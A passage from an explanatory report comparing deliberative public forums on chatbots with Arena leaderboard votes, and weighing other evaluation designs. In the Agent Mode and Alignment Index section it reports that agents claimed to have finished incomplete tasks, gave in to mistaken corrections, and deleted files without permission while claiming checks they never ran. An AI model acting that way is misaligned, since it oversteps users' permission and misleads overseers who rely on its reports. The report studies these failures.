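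Participants also considered people outside the conversation, who have no vote on Arena. Some proposals were about using a chatbot for help with a romantic relationship. By the end, between 52 and 67 percent of participants in each country opposed this if the other person doesn't know, and majorities accepted it if the other person does. The friend who receives a farewell message might well also want to know that a chatbot drafted it.

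### Which changes came from deliberation

People can change their answers between two surveys without deliberating. They may follow the news, or the first survey may set them thinking. Chang and colleagues therefore subtracted the controls' change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

The American participants' average rating of the undisclosed use of past conversations fell by 0.97 points. The control group's fell by 0.37 points, so the estimated effect of taking part was a drop of 0.60 points. Nearly two fifths of the participants' shift would probably have happened anyway. The table gives the American results for six proposals.

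| Proposal | Participants | Controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, user not told | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |
| Use past conversations, user told and able to delete them | 6.98 → 7.50 | 7.49 → 7.50 | +0.51 |
| As humanlike as possible, user not told | 3.30 → 2.76 | 3.70 → 3.58 | −0.42 |
| As humanlike as possible, user told | 5.56 → 5.66 | 5.35 → 5.74 | −0.30 |
| Friendly companionship only | 7.50 → 7.55 | 7.49 → 7.30 | +0.25 |
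| Any use the user likes, including romance, if told | 4.40 → 4.55 | 4.67 → 4.70 | +0.11 |

In the United States, only the two effects on past conversations are statistically significant. American opposition to undisclosed humanlike design rose ten points, but the difference from the control group could be due to chance. In Brazil, the effect on the same proposal was −0.52 and statistically significant.

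Deliberation may not explain the result for conversations that users can delete. American participants started half a point below the controls and ended level with them, which would also happen if they had given unusually low ratings the first time and then returned to their normal level. The other two significant American effects, on citing sources and on how often a chatbot should say that it is a bot, have the same problem. The shift against undisclosed use of past conversations is the best American evidence that deliberation changed minds, because the two groups began almost level and ended well apart.

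Chang and colleagues made 144 of these comparisons, on 36 proposals in four countries, and found 30 significant effects. Chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions but had no clear effect on most, and a few of the 30 effects are probably due to chance. The German results need the most caution because participants and controls there already differed significantly on 13 proposals before the event, and five of the eight significant German effects are on those proposals.

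The effects on support for chatbots using past conversations were the most consistent across countries. Relative to the controls, support for undisclosed use fell in every country, by between 0.46 points in Germany and 1.15 in Brazil. Support for use with notice and a way to delete the history rose in every country, by 0.33 to 0.99 points. Both effects were significant in every country except Germany.

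### Forums on AI agents

Meta and Stanford's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, and another 1,033 were in the control group, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users know about it and have control. They also liked agents that ask clarifying questions, and preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardized ones.

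In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in the first Industry-Wide Forum, which had 503 participants from the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of assuming them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. The lab has announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies.

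Both accounts of the Industry-Wide Forum report its results without percentages or a comparison with controls, so they don't show whether deliberation changed anyone's mind. They are still useful as a check on the 2023 results. Across the 2023 and 2024 forums, separate samples in nine countries supported a chatbot or agent having a memory if similar conditions were met, which is better evidence than any one forum alone.

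The forums also show that Americans' views of AI have become less positive. A third forum, in November 2025, was about AI glasses and other wearable devices. A June 2026 report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares that forum's 319 American participants with earlier samples. The share of American participants who thought after deliberating that AI had a positive impact on their lives fell from 54.4 percent in 2023 to 47.2 percent in 2025, a drop of 7.2 points (the report's text gives 9.7, which doesn't match its table). The share who thought so before deliberating fell further, from 49.8 to 38.2 percent.

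In all ten national samples, participants were more positive about AI after deliberating, by 1.1 to 11.8 points. These figures don't take controls into account, so part of the rise may not be due to deliberation. Still, they are evidence against the idea that hearing the arguments simply makes people more afraid of AI.

### Who agrees with whom

An average can stay the same while many people change their minds in opposite directions. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such shifts in the 2023 forum and in a larger 2022 forum, where 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed safety in virtual worlds. Two of the researchers also worked on the report by Chang and colleagues.

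Suppose Ana rates a proposal higher than Ben does before the discussions. If she still does afterwards, the pair has kept its order, and if Ben now rates it higher, they have swapped. Goyal and colleagues checked every pair of people on every question and calculated a measure called Kendall's tau:

tau = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that swap

Tau measures only changes in who is more supportive than whom. It is 1 if no pair of people swaps order and 0 if half of the pairs do. It stays at 1 if everyone moves up by one point, or if everyone moves a tenth of the way toward the average.

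Participants changed places more than controls did on 93 percent of the questions in 2023 and 97 percent in 2022. The effect was very consistent but small. In 2023, the median tau was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, which means that about 34 percent of pairs swapped among participants and 31 percent among controls, who only answered the same questions twice. Much of a single rating is evidently noise, and the same is probably true of a single vote.

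Participants moved closer together on some questions and further apart on others. The researchers measured disagreement on each question by the variance, or spread, of the ratings. The spread fell on nearly every question among controls, but it rose on 39 percent of questions among participants in 2022. When participants discussed chatbots in 2023, the spread narrowed on 40 of the 44 questions. It shrank by more than a tenth on 20 of them, compared with 6 for controls. But some divisions lasted. Americans under 45 were much more willing than older ones to let people use chatbots for romance, and that gap was only a little smaller at the end.

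Goyal and colleagues think the extra reordering shows that people reconsidered their positions instead of moving toward the group's average. Tau alone can't establish this, because people would also change places if the discussions had merely confused them.

A 2021 deliberative poll on political, climate and economic reforms gives some support to the researchers' view. The researchers used a language model to label 6,232 statements by the 617 participants, who met at American colleges in 116 small groups. Groups that heard more support for a proposal moved further toward it, and the link was stronger when speakers backed up their points. New ideas made no clear difference. This suggests people responded to reasons. However, the researchers counted a point as well justified if the speaker gave examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can persuade people of something false, as a convincing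 chatbot answer can.

### Who takes part

People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may not be typical. Only 9.4 percent of those YouGov first interviewed took part in the 2023 forum. About 60 percent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, so the forum probably attracted people interested in technology. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for differences in curiosity or free time.

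The control group doesn't solve this problem, because the controls had also said they were interested. The organizers assigned people to the two groups at random, but 74 percent of the controls completed the second survey, compared with 39 percent of those invited to the discussions. This uneven dropout may have made the groups less alike, which could explain why they differed so much in Germany.

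Chang and colleagues reply that their participants represent the four countries well. They also found that chatbot users and non-users generally held similar views and changed them in the same direction. This suggests that self-selection affects the exact percentages more than the direction of the changes. The percentages can still matter, since in the United States, support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, was 20 to 30 points higher among chatbot users than among non-users.

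Arena's voters select themselves too, but researchers can't weight their votes, so the deliberative polls are clearly better on this point.

### Who pays and who writes the questions

Meta makes the products that participants were judging, and it sponsored most of these forums and chose the countries for the 2023 one. Stanford CDDRL, the research center that houses Fishkin's lab, warned in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* that competition and profit could lead technology companies to overlook ordinary people's concerns.

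There is little sign that the sponsors got only the answers they wanted. Meta sells AI glasses, but in the 2025 forum on wearables, opposition to glasses that constantly monitor their surroundings and record without the wearer's involvement rose from 54.7 to 72.7 percent. Outside advisers also vetted the briefing materials.

The choice of questions is a more serious concern. None of the proposals in the 2023 results is about whether chatbots should correct users who are wrong or avoid flattering them. One proposal would let chatbots use a person's emotional cues to "offer the greatest potential support", if the user knows about it. In each country, between 61 and 76 percent of participants supported this in the end, but the wording assumes that using the cues helps. Participants might have answered differently if the proposal had mentioned that the same cues could help a company keep people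 talking.

Sponsors also decide what to do with the results. Meta says it will periodically report how each forum affects its decisions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wants a citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI developers and national governments. Smaller public bodies have already held assemblies. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, Snohomish County in Washington State brought together 40 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss how the county should use AI. The residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

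### Briefings and group pressure

Participants may have changed their minds because of the briefing materials, not the discussion. The controls received no briefing, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of reading from that of talking. Trying a chatbot may also have changed some minds. The share of American participants who had ever used one rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent between the two surveys. A third group that received only the briefing would help separate these causes.

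For Fishkin's purpose, it doesn't matter which part of the process changed people's minds, as long as the information was balanced. Opinions on humanlike chatbots shifted in opposite directions in Spain and Germany, which suggests that the materials didn't simply push everyone the same way. But a slant on one topic, such as privacy, could still have caused a shift that appeared in every country.

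Participants may also have learned less from the briefing than "informed opinion" suggests. After the 2023 forum, 49.6 percent of American participants knew what it means when a chatbot hallucinates (makes something up), up from 34.0 percent before. Only 24.4 percent knew what kind of data developers use to train language models, although the briefing materials contained both answers. Participants may not have needed these facts to decide whether they want a chatbot to keep their conversations, but many could still be guessing on more technical questions after a weekend of discussion.

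Group pressure is harder to assess. In the 2021 poll, even people who said nothing about a proposal tended to move toward the view they heard. When their group's statements were one step more favorable on average, such as supportive instead of neutral, the silent members' ratings rose about 1.2 points more on the ten-point scale, compared with 1.6 points more for all members together. The silent members may have found the arguments convincing or just gone along with the group.

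Random assignment limits the effect of pressure within any one group. The organizers of the 2023 forum randomly assigned people to 792 small groups. If a forceful speaker pulls one group toward a proposal, another will probably pull a different group away from it, and the two effects mostly cancel out in the national average. They won't cancel out if the same kind of person, such as someone confident and well educated, tends to dominate everywhere, but the speaking queue and the 45-second limit make that less likely. The software may also be a source of pressure, since 20 percent of the Americans in the wearables forum agreed that it had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

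### How long the changes last

The lab hopes that informed public opinion can give developers "durable steers", but participants answered the second survey right after the event. They then went back to their usual news and friends, and some may have returned to their old opinions within weeks. A survey six months later would show how much of the change had lasted.

Even if the changes fade, the opinions people held at the end of the weekend may still be their best ones, just as a jury's verdict keeps its value after the jurors forget the evidence. Fading matters more to a company that wants to predict what its customers will accept, since almost none of them will have deliberated.

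The conclusions can also go out of date as chatbots change. Participants in 2023 were thinking of that year's chatbots, and organizers can't recruit a new national sample for every model. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tests whether AI agents could take part in many more discussions on people's behalf.

### Judging rules and judging answers

Participants in all these forums judged rules for chatbots, while Arena's voters judge answers. This is the forums' main limit as evidence about leaderboards, because people can support a rule and still vote against an answer that follows it. For example, someone may sincerely want chatbots to correct people's mistakes, but prefer an answer that leaves their own mistake uncorrected.

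People who agree on a rule may disagree about how it applies to a particular case. More than 70 percent of participants in each country ended up wanting to limit chatbots to friendly companionship. Some of them would accept a chatbot that tells a lonely user it missed him, while others would say this goes too far.

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her friend had attended a forum and concluded that chatbots should always present the other person's side of a conflict. Her conclusion would give developers useful guidance and support Model B's answer, which pointed out that the friend may not have known how the joke came across. But it wouldn't show which advice was better for her. That depends on what the friend is like, which she knows better than a group of strangers would, even after a briefing.

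The forums cover some things that votes on answers can't. Their clearest results are about whether a company tells people how it uses their conversations and lets them delete the records. A visitor comparing two answers on Arena sees none of this, so a chatbot could come first on the leaderboard while its maker uses people's conversations in ways that most of them would reject after a weekend of deliberation.

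To learn how deliberation affects votes, researchers would have to ask people to judge the same answers twice. Voters would first choose between two answers, as they do on Arena. They would then see a fact-check, hear the case for each answer, discuss it with others and choose again. None of the forums included a test like this. The test would also need a control group that votes twice without deliberating, because many people would change their choice anyway. Suppose 60 percent of each group chose Model A at first. If 58 percent of the controls but only 40 percent of the people who deliberated chose it the second time, deliberation would have reversed the result. If those who deliberated also stayed near 58 percent, their quick votes would have been a good guide to their considered judgment, at least for that kind of question.

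## What would come closer to measuring people's interests?

Researchers and companies have tried four kinds of evaluation that might come closer to measuring people's interests than quick votes do. They have compared a chatbot's influence on opinions with that of a deliberative poll, turned rules written by the public into tests, tracked what happens after people get an answer, and had AI agents act as members of the public. The table shows roughly what it takes to test one new model.

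| Approach | What it measures | Cost and speed | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation as a yardstick | Whether a chatbot moves opinions as deliberation does | About 700 paid participants for one short chat each; days, once the polls exist | Train the model to push people toward the published results |
| Public rules as tests | Whether answers follow rules that people agreed on | Very little; hours, once someone has written the test | Train on the test questions |
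| Outcomes | What happens during and after use | Almost nothing for records of use; months and thousands of people for a trial | Make users feel that things went well |
| Simulated citizens | What AI agents with citizens' profiles conclude | Very little; hours | Pick a favorable model to play the citizens |

### Deliberation as a yardstick

A chatbot can change someone's mind by informing her or by manipulating her, and she may not be able to tell which. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes to judge this influence against deliberative polls, which measure how people's views change after they hear balanced arguments. It uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, one of which was Meta's forum on chatbots. The others covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting rules. If poll participants became more favorable to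 a proposal, a chatbot that moves its users the same way is more likely to be informing them.

In the experiment, 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, talked to one of six models and rated the proposals again. The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, came from six companies and had no instructions to persuade. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked about travel.

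About 44 percent of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On the 11-point scale, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. The average shift on each proposal correlated with the shift in the original poll for politics (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no clear correlation among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the topic seems to have caused the correlation.

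This is encouraging, but a shared slant could produce the same correlation. If the experts who wrote the polls' briefings leaned the same way as the texts that chatbots learn from, the briefings and the chatbots would both push people in that direction, whether or not it was right. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no briefing is free of bias. The polls are also a noisy measure, since some of the participants' shifts in the 2023 forum also appeared in its control group.

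Unlike the polls, the chatbots didn't bring people closer together. The standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. The researchers suggest chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than people with opposing views do, but didn't test this. The evidence that chatbots push people apart is weak, because the spread didn't rise significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07). Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

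Participants rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most measures. Yet the six models didn't differ significantly overall in how they changed people's opinions. A vote on the conversations would therefore have ranked some models above others even though they apparently influenced people about equally. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point on a single proposal.

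Hewitt and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a training target. A chatbot could produce the same shifts as a poll by very different means, and training would reward it either way. A chatbot might also do better than a poll, for example by telling people about facts that came to light later. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the most recent poll. Training on the benchmark would teach a chatbot to lead users to conclusions that other people reached as long ago as 2019.

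### Rules written by the public

The benchmark covers only public policy, so it can't assess advice about a quarrel, but rules can cover almost any conversation. Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, teaches a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had the public write the list. The researchers came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI.

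They recruited 1,002 Americans who matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything that training couldn't achieve, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

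The software sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and scored each statement by the level of agreement in both:

consensus score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

The cutoff was about 0.72. Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second. A statement supported by everyone in the first group and 65 percent of the second has 88 percent support overall, but it scores 0.65 and fails. A statement with 86 percent support in each group scores 0.74 and passes.

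*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this objection by protecting the smaller of the two groups, but it doesn't protect a minority scattered across both, such as people with a rare illness.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, math, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. The public's rules did no measurable damage in these tests, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed them. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far models trained this way follow a specific principle.

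To find out whether a chatbot follows the public's rules, testers have to turn each rule into questions and marking criteria. Suppose the public agrees that a chatbot should present the other person's side when a user describes a conflict. Testers could write 200 accounts of quarrels and check whether each answer offers a plausible innocent explanation for the other person's behavior. A model that does so in 150 answers would score 75 percent. Unlike an Arena score, this figure would fall if every chatbot got worse at the same time.

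The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* describes Weval, a free platform the organization built so that doctors, teachers and other professionals can test models on their own criteria. One evaluation, reported in the organization's *Democracy and AI*, tested models on practical civic questions ahead of Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied local context. A worldwide average of votes would hardly reflect this failure, because few voters ask about Sri Lankan elections. Mental health professionals helped develop another evaluation, on suicidality, child safety and psychotic symptoms. A quick vote is especially poor evidence on these subjects, because the person voting may be in crisis.

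A rule that suits one country may not suit another. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that how much oversight people want for AI agents often depends on whether their society trusts institutions or technology more.

Testers can keep some questions secret so developers can't train on them. It's harder to stop a model from following a rule mechanically, for example by adding a sentence about the other person's side to every answer, even when the user has described years of abuse. Human markers might notice this, but they cost more than AI judges. AI judges also have biases. Arena reported in September 2026 that they preferred their own answers 70 percent more often than humans preferred those answers.

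### What happens after the answer

Even an answer that gets good marks can turn out badly for the person who follows it. The simplest way to find out would be for the site to ask the user, perhaps a month after she votes, whether she followed the advice, how it turned out and which answer she would pick now. The shopping experiment in *RLHS* showed that these later judgments can differ from first reactions. But Arena can't easily contact voters who haven't registered, and people whose advice went badly wrong may be more likely to reply. A voter who has read both answers also can't tell how either one would have affected her if she had read only that one.

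Arena's agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, is a step toward measuring outcomes. In Agent Mode, a user gives a whole job, such as building a website, to one unnamed model that Arena picks at random. A session can last hundreds of turns. Arena scores the model on four equally weighted signals from the session's record.

| Signal | What Arena looks for |
|---|---|
| Task completion | Users confirm that the task is done |
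| Praise vs complaint | Users write more praise than complaints during a task |
| Steerability | After a user corrects the agent, its next response is satisfactory |
| Bash reliability | The agent needs few retries after its own mistake in a typed command |

A model's result on each signal is its lead over the average model. If users confirm 70 percent of tasks with one model and 62 percent with the average model, the first model leads by 8 points.

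A big advantage of Agent Mode is that it assigns models at random, so every model gets a similar mix of people and jobs. If users chose their own models, a model popular with experienced programmers might look better because those programmers give clearer instructions. Arena is in effect running a continuous randomized trial. It had 160,480 tasks in one week around the launch, and by August it had analyzed more than 1.7 million sessions.

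Three of the four signals still depend on whether the user is pleased, and the fourth measures the agent's technical skill. If the baker's new order page exposes her customers' addresses, she will probably still confirm that the task is done. Steerability could reward sycophancy, since an agent that gives in to a mistaken correction gets credit if the user is satisfied. Arena observed in June that when agents push back, they usually sound firm but then give in. It also found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which would raise their scores if users believed them.

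In October 2026, Arena launched a separate Alignment Index, which counts failures of this kind. These include going beyond what the user asked for or permitted, attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and claiming to have finished a task that isn't finished. Across 90,000 sessions with 27 models, Arena found that newer generations did better, but even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they never performed. The index comes closer to measuring people's interests than a vote does, because it can detect harm that the user hasn't noticed. However, a model's failures on the index don't lower its place in the main agent ranking.

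An AI agent can test software more directly by using it. In November, Arena reported that training a model only on feedback from such tests raised its score by 50 Arena points, enough to win 57 percent of battles against its earlier self. This suggests that votes on apps partly reflect whether the apps work.

Arena's *Product Changelog* describes another recent addition, AutoEvals, which rank models with reward models built from millions of users' preferences. AutoEvals score a new model before people have voted on it, but they don't bring scores closer to people's interests, because they inherit whatever biases the votes have.

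None of these measures shows how people are doing weeks later. Companies could find out by making randomized trials routine. They would give consenting users one of two models for a month, then compare how the two groups were doing. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed:

people per model = 16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction with social interactions by 0.2 standard deviations compared with a neutral one. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference that large, a trial needs 400 people per model. For a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, it needs 6,400. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately made their chatbots behave differently, so differences between leading models may well be as small as 0.05. Developers may also replace a model before the trial is over.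 Routine trials are therefore better suited to comparing kinds of behavior, such as taking the user's side or staying neutral, than to keeping a weekly ranking.

A trial is much harder for a developer to game if it measures a concrete outcome, such as whether a tenant got his deposit back. Counting return visits rewards dependence, and asking people how they feel about the advice may reward flattery.

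### Simulated citizens

Surveying people is slow and expensive, so some researchers hope that AI agents can stand in for them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min et al., 2026) tested this against a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it had studied the issue, and after a three-day session.

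The researchers created 498 agents with each of six models. Every agent had the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real person who had answered the first survey. The agents answered the question, read summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again, then debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favored resuming construction.

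| Stage | Real panel | Lowest and highest of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0 | 28.7 to 89.0 |
| After reading | 59.3 | 34.0 to 63.3 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

The agents' opening answers differed significantly from the panel's in five of the six models. Reading made the real panel slightly more favorable to resuming construction, but it made the agents' answers less favorable in five models. The panel's views barely changed during its three-day session, while the agents' answers shifted by as much as 18 points in some models. In all six, most agents' final answers favored halting construction, the opposite of the panel's conclusion.

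Much of the change in the agents' positions didn't come from their debates, although the debates looked convincing. When Jang and colleagues kept each agent from seeing what the others wrote, the final percentages differed by at most 9 points from those after a debate. In another test, they gave agents an argument against their position. When the researchers presented it as something the agent itself had said earlier, between 81 and 93 percent switched sides. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source.

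The simulation was much simpler than the real session, which had expert presentations and moderators. Better simulations might reproduce the discussion more closely, but they wouldn't correct the agents' starting opinions. Agents also disagree with each other less than people do. On questions from a Korean national survey about the environment, two agents with the same sex, age, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people.

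A simulated panel therefore can't replace a human one. Anyone who ran one could also choose the result by choosing the model, since the same citizens' profiles produced anywhere from 29 to 89 percent support depending on the model. But agents may be useful for preparing a human discussion. During the debates, they nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues couldn't check whether real people would raise the same reasons.

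### A combined design

Quick votes cover far more questions than any of these methods, so it makes sense to keep them and check a sample. Suppose Arena wants to know whether its votes between two leading models, A and B, reflect users' interests on health, money and relationships. It could draw 400 of their battles on these subjects at random, with the users' consent and names removed. One limitation is that users who consent may have less sensitive problems than those who refuse.

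A panel recruited to match the population would then judge the same answers twice, a kind of test the deliberative forums did not include. Between the two judgments, half of the panel would see a fact-check and discuss the answers in groups of five. The other half would serve as controls, with no fact-check or discussion.

The rule of thumb also gives the size of the panel. Count a switch from B to A as +1, a switch from A to B as −1 and no switch as 0. If 30 percent of choices change, the squared standard deviation is about 0.3. To detect a shift of 7 percentage points relative to the controls, each half of the panel has to make

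16 × 0.3 / 0.07² ≈ 980 choices

People who discuss an answer together tend to end up agreeing, so five of their choices carry less information than five independent ones. Doubling the number of choices, to about 2,000, roughly allows for this. If each person judges five pairs of answers in a two-hour session, 400 people in 80 groups can cover all 400 battles. With 400 controls, the panel needs 800 people who finish.

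Arena would have to recruit more people than that, because some wouldn't finish. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 80 percent of the people recruited (1,173 of 1,465) finished a half-hour session that included an online discussion in groups of three. At that rate, Arena would need to recruit 1,000 people for the panel. But only 39 percent of those invited to Meta's weekend forum completed it, and at that rate Arena would need more than 1,000 for the discussion groups alone. The same experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues suggests a quick way to improve the discussions. A seven-minute conversation with a chatbot that asked people about their reasoning, without arguing for either side, raised the quality of the later discussions by 0.31 standard deviations compared with watching an unrelated video.

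The panel can't say how the advice worked out, because the problems weren't their own. To find out, Arena would give other users with similar questions an answer from only one of the two models, chosen at random. Six weeks later, it would ask whether they had followed the advice, what happened and how it affected anyone else. One answer probably has less effect than weeks of conversation, so the survey should be able to detect a difference as small as 0.1 standard deviations, which takes 1,600 replies per model. If half of the users reply, Arena would have to enroll 6,400 people across the two models. That is equal to 5 percent of the sessions Agent Mode handled in one week around its launch, though few of those were about personal problems.

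Paying participants would cost about $35,000 at Li and colleagues' rate of $20 an hour, with two hours for each person in the discussion groups, one hour for each control and ten minutes for each follow-up reply. Fact-checking 400 pairs of answers might add $20,000 if each pair takes an hour at $50. Staff and software would cost extra, but a company with the revenue Constantin reported, about $100 million a year, could afford to do this several times a year.

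The panel couldn't do this for every pair of models, because the current top ten make 45 pairs, which would take 36,000 panelists. It would be better to spread the 400 battles across all ten models and find out which kinds of questions lead people to change their choices. If considered choices matched quick ones on money but not on relationships, Arena could rely on votes for questions about money and publish the panel's results beside the votes for questions about relationships. With 100 battles for each of four subjects, however, the panel could detect only shifts of about 14 points or more.

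Developers wouldn't know which battles the panel would see, and their supporters couldn't volunteer to join it. The main risk is that developers would train on the panel's choices. A model could then learn to persuade a discussion group, as Wen and colleagues' chatbot learned to persuade hurried readers, and the panel would become a worse check on it. Arena would have to keep the panel's choices out of the preference data it shares with developers, even though some of its customers would want them.
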